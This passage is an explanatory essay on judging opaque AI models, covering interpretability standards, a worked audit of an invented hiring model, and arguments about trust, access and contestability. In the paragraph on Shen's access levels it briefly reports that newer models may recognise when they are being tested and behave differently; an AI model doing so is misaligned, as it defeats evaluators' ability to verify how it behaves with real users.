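The explanatory power of a hypothesis H for evidence E runs from −1, where H perfectly explains the absence of E, to 1, where H perfectly explains E. The pneumonia records are consistent with two explanations, that intensive care saved asthma patients and that asthma itself protects people. Suppose these are equally likely and the only possibilities, and someone finds records of asthma patients who did not receive intensive care. A high death rate among those patients might have a probability of 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second. Finding a high death rate would then raise the first explanation's probability from 0.5 to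 0.9, and not finding one would lower it to 0.1, so its explanatory power would be (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the death rate's probabilities under the two explanations were 0.9 and 0.8 instead, finding it would raise the first explanation's probability only to about 0.53, and its explanatory power would be about 0.23.

They prefer this gradual view of evidence to a strict rule that one contrary result refutes a hypothesis, partly because any threshold for refutation is somewhat arbitrary. The gradual view suits these cases well because most of the measurements were noisy. However, it also lets a company treat each bad result as only slight evidence against its claim and never give the claim up. An agreed threshold, even an arbitrary one, helps when someone has to decide whether to keep using a model.

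*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) offers two scales for comparing the repairs. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action they recommend, and validation is how much evidence they have that it helps. The edit to the asthma term was concrete but had little validation. The new label for the health score was equally concrete and had more validation. Van Hollen's call for OpenAI to withdraw models that can't be monitored sufficiently is not yet concrete, because it doesn't set a threshold for sufficient monitoring.

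Orgad and colleagues also recommend checking that a repair doesn't change unrelated behaviour and that it works better than ordinary alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning. They criticize researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

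### How researchers test explanations

In *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues including Rudin surveyed how far the field meets such standards. They collected 617 papers on explaining models from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to explain and only 11% included a study with users.

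The larger percentages are more dependable than the smaller ones. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22, or 88%. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in nine, the result could be 11% for something that no paper contained. The broad finding that new methods greatly outnumber definitions and user studies would still hold with errors of this size.

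Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten cited the rigorous research behind it. Yet 26 of the 34 said that the explanations had helped moderately or significantly.

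The researchers acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. A user who likes an explanation but cannot check it is in much the same position as the radiologist whose map looks right even for a random network. The checklist that Moshkovitz and colleagues propose would therefore require every paper on explanations to describe an experiment that could refute its main claim.

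### Rewriting "this hiring model is a black box"

The criteria are easiest to apply one at a time. In this invented example, an employer uses a vendor's model to choose which applicants for accounting jobs to interview, and a rejected applicant complains. Each version of her complaint adds something to the previous one.

1. This hiring model is a black box.
2. Rejected applicants cannot find out whether the model marked them down for a career break.
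3. The vendor trained the model to predict whom recruiters had invited in the past, and those recruiters avoided people with career breaks.
4. If an auditor adds a one-year break to applications that the model accepted, many of the applicants will lose their interviews.
5. A one-year break will cost more of them their interviews than a year's less experience with no break.
6. If the difference is smaller than two percentage points, the complaint is wrong.

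The fifth version matters because an applicant with a break has also worked a year less, and an employer may reasonably value experience. To separate the two effects, the auditor takes 1,000 accepted applications and makes two altered copies of each. One has a year's gap between jobs. In the other, the first job starts a year later, so the total experience matches the first copy's but there is no gap. The model scores both copies.

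| | Shorter experience: keeps interview | Shorter experience: loses interview |
|---|---|---|
| Career break: keeps interview | 790 | 30 |
| Career break: loses interview | 150 | 30 |

The break makes 180 applicants lose their interviews and the shorter experience makes 60 lose theirs, a difference of 12 percentage points. The two copies had different results for 180 applicants. If the break itself made no difference, about 90 of these applicants should have lost the interview only in the copy with the break, give or take about 7 (the standard deviation, √180 / 2). The actual number is 150, so chance is a very poor explanation.

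The result confirms that the model penalizes career breaks, but not yet that the training label is responsible. To test that, the vendor would have to retrain the model on the same applications with a different label, such as supervisors' ratings after a year in the job, and the auditor would have to repeat the test. If the difference fell below two points, that would show that the original label caused the penalty and that changing it fixes the problem.

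A careful employer would check more than this number. The model may use other entries, such as the year of graduation, as a substitute for the break. Supervisors also rate only the people the employer hired, so if recruiters rarely hired anyone after a career break, the new label will contain little evidence about such people. Interviewing some rejected applicants at random would provide some of the missing evidence.

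The rewritten complaint establishes what the model does and leaves the employer to justify it. The employer might reply that people who have taken career breaks do worse at the job, which is a separate claim that the random interviews would help to test. Even if it proved true on average, people could still think it unfair to penalize someone for having cared for a sick parent.

### Is opacity an objection in itself?

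The applicant might decline to name a career break or any other fault, and say that nobody should decide her future with a model that people cannot inspect. Rudin makes a strong case for this position in high-stakes decisions. One of her arguments is that people often have to combine a score with facts from outside the database, which is hard if they don't know what the score already includes. COMPAS scores, for example, don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and she thinks many judges may not know this.

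Rudin also argues that a company can profit from an opaque model without being responsible for its mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a complicated form, while the company that designed the form loses nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a proprietary model from the company BreezoMeter, which rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding their cars covered in ash. According to Rudin, a free government index would have given a reliable result, and the public will never learn what went wrong with the proprietary model.

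Part of this case is about secrecy more than complexity. Judges could learn from one sentence in the COMPAS report that the score does not account for the current crime, and BreezoMeter could investigate its failure and publish the cause. Neither step would require a simpler model, although a simple public model would have made both problems easier to notice.

Rudin's proposed remedy applies to complexity too. For certain high-stakes decisions, a government would forbid any black box if an interpretable model performed equally well, and sellers would have to show that no such model existed. Under a weaker rule, sellers would only have to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. She concedes that the stricter rule could discourage companies from working on socially useful problems if it were applied too broadly.

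Her proposal makes opacity a testable objection even when nobody has identified an error. The objection is that a readable model would do the job as well, and a thorough search that found only worse ones would count against it. The result depends heavily on how thoroughly the seller searches and how it measures performance, since accuracy on hospital records would never have exposed the asthma problem. The weaker rule is easier to enforce, because a regulator can check a reported figure more easily than a claim that no readable model performs as well.

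The main reply is that people can reasonably rely on things they do not understand. In philosophy, reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about models, and points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen describes four levels of access:

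- Level 0: the person does not know that the model exists.
- Level 1: the person knows about the model but can run it only in limited ways.
- Level 2: the person can run it at will, on any input and for any task.
- Level 3: the person can also see how it works.

Shen argues that level 2 is enough to judge whether a model deserves trust. Shen takes trusting a model to mean expecting it to meet a particular standard of behaviour, such as a maximum error rate for a certain group of patients. Someone who can run the model on suitable cases can measure whether it meets that standard. Reading the model is therefore unnecessary, and for a complicated model it is also insufficient, just as programmers do not trust a large program until they have run it.

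The conclusion follows if people can state the standard and obtain suitable cases. The Pittsburgh group could not fully do either, because it feared patterns that nobody had thought of and had no data on asthma patients at home. Shen accepts that interpretability can help when people cannot fully specify what they want, and that testing a black box can take enormous effort. Newer models may also recognize when they are being tested. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even unrestricted testing may not reveal how it behaves with customers.

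Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends the use of opaque models in science on different grounds. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen had argued that scientists cannot responsibly vouch for classifications they cannot explain. Peters replies that human minds are opaque too. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's can point to features of the scan, describe her training and cite her record, but she cannot fully explain what led her to the diagnosis. If the lack of a full explanation disqualified a model, it would also disqualify the radiologist.

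Koskinen took Peters to mean that verified reliability is enough, but Peters expressly denies this. He wants developers to make sure that a model is accurate, experts have validated it, scientists in the field help design and update it, and someone monitors and constrains its performance. He also wants post-hoc explanations that are understandable, plausible, consistent, and sufficiently faithful and complete. Much of this demanding list concerns what people do around the model.

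His confidence in explanations seems less justified. He suggests that developers can trust a feature more if several methods, such as LIME and SHAP, all highlight it. But methods can agree because they share a weakness, as when saliency methods all respond to edges. He also suggests changing the highlighted features to see whether the output changes, which is a much better test.

Konrad and colleagues extend the comparison with human experts. Patients accept surgeons whose thinking nobody can inspect, but those surgeons have passed examinations, and hospitals, courts and licensing boards can monitor them, hear complaints and stop them from operating. Konrad and colleagues propose six equivalent conditions for using a model in a particular setting: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way to contest results, and a procedure for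 withdrawing the model. Each condition scores 1 if it is present and documented and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so a model with excellent test results but no route for appeals would score 0.

This comparison supports the use of opaque models in principle but counts against many of them in practice, because a hospital can appeal to a model's demonstrated reliability only if someone keeps checking it. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9.0% of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a study designed in advance to follow the device after it went on sale.

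Opacity alone is not evidence that a particular output is wrong, and a well-tested black box can deserve more trust than a readable rule that nobody has tested. Opacity is still a fair objection to a particular use if the seller has not shown that the model is reliable there, if a readable model would do as well, or if people cannot list the dangerous failures in advance. These conditions concern evidence and alternatives, so someone can check them without first finding an error in the model.

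Other people object on moral grounds. They think an employer owes a rejected applicant a reason even if its model never makes a mistake. It is easy to check whether she received a reason, but no measurement could show that she had no right to one. The criteria should not be used to dismiss this objection, because its supporters make no prediction about the model.

### Who has to supply the specifics?

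A rule that critics must name a fault would favour the companies that reveal the least. Loomis could see his answers and scores but could not run the software, which is level 1 access on Shen's scale. A person at level 0 cannot object at all. Many of the most powerful models, which cause the most concern, are also among the hardest for outsiders to examine, because companies withhold the weights that most interpretability methods need. Orgad and colleagues identify this lack of access as a major barrier.

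It is fairer to ask critics to propose a test than to produce a result. The job applicant cannot submit 2,000 altered applications, but she can describe the experiment and say what outcome would prove her wrong. The employer is much better placed to run it, because it already has the applications and can easily run the model on them. If a trade secret is at stake, an independent auditor can run the test and publish only the result.

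The criteria also protect companies, because without them a critic could answer every test a company passes with a new suspicion. A company can reasonably decline to investigate a complaint that specifies no possible result, or one whose test would cost far more than the harm it might prevent. Refusing a cheap, well-defined test is weak evidence that the company expects to fail, since it may be worried about leaks or lawsuits instead.

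Researchers need more freedom than this when they are still looking for problems. People found the gap in the pneumonia project's heart-rate data by looking through the model's curves, and nobody had predicted it. Orgad and colleagues report that the computer scientist David Bau defended curiosity-driven research in 2025, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They agree that such work is essential, and cite a 2021 study by Geva and colleagues that described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory. The study recommended no specific action, but it helped inspire later methods for editing the facts a model has stored.

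Moshkovitz and colleagues are less patient with new methods for explaining models to users. They consider the argument that deep learning also succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it, and reply that its developers could see accuracy improving on shared benchmarks, but explanation research has no comparable signal. They exempt research whose main aim is to understand how networks work. This exemption is sensible if it applies to claims instead of whole projects. A researcher can explore a model without a hypothesis, but needs one before telling a hospital that the model is unsafe.

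### Testing whether a person can contest a result

One of the most common complaints about opaque models is that an affected person cannot check or contest the result. This complaint is about the institution, though it sounds like a general protest against opacity. Anyone with the institution's cooperation can test it without access to the model's internals. Konrad and colleagues suggest recording whether people have a way to appeal, how long replies take and how the appeals turn out.

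Those records are a good start but could mislead. An office that rejects every appeal within two days would have an excellent response time, and one that grants half of its appeals may be granting the wrong ones. Checking for these errors requires knowing which appeals should succeed.

An auditor could arrange this by planting mistakes. Suppose the employer in the hiring example agrees to process 200 volunteers' applications, each with one wrong entry. In 100 of them, the mistake turns an interview into a rejection, which the auditor has confirmed by running the model with and without it. In the other 100, the applicant would have been rejected anyway. The volunteers know their true details and use only the channels open to ordinary applicants. The staff who handle appeals do not know which applications are part of the test.

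| Stage | Mistake changed the result | Mistake made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 100 |
| Volunteer discovers the mistake | 70 | 70 |
| Employer replies within 30 days | 50 | 50 |
| Employer reverses the rejection | 15 | 5 |

In these invented figures, a person with a valid complaint has a 15% chance of redress. For comparison, the auditor could plant similar mistakes in the employer's payroll records, where staff might correct 80 out of 100. The objection to the hiring model's opacity would fail if the model's appeals process corrected mistakes at about the same rate without reversing many rejections that the mistakes had not caused. The limit on wrong reversals keeps the employer from passing by granting every appeal.

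The stage at which a complaint failed also indicates what to repair. Thirty valid complaints failed because the volunteers never discovered the wrong entry, which the employer could address by showing applicants the data it holds on them. Another 20 received no reply in time. The largest group, 35, failed at the last stage, where staff had the correct information but left the result unchanged. Rodríguez also failed at this stage. If staff had to enter the correction and run the model again, most of these cases should succeed, and the auditor could repeat the exercise to check this.

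Planting mistakes tests only whether people can correct facts about themselves. A rejected applicant who thinks the model should ignore career breaks has no wrong entry to report, and she sees only the decision on her own application. She would need a way to request the test with altered applications, or an organization that could request it for her.
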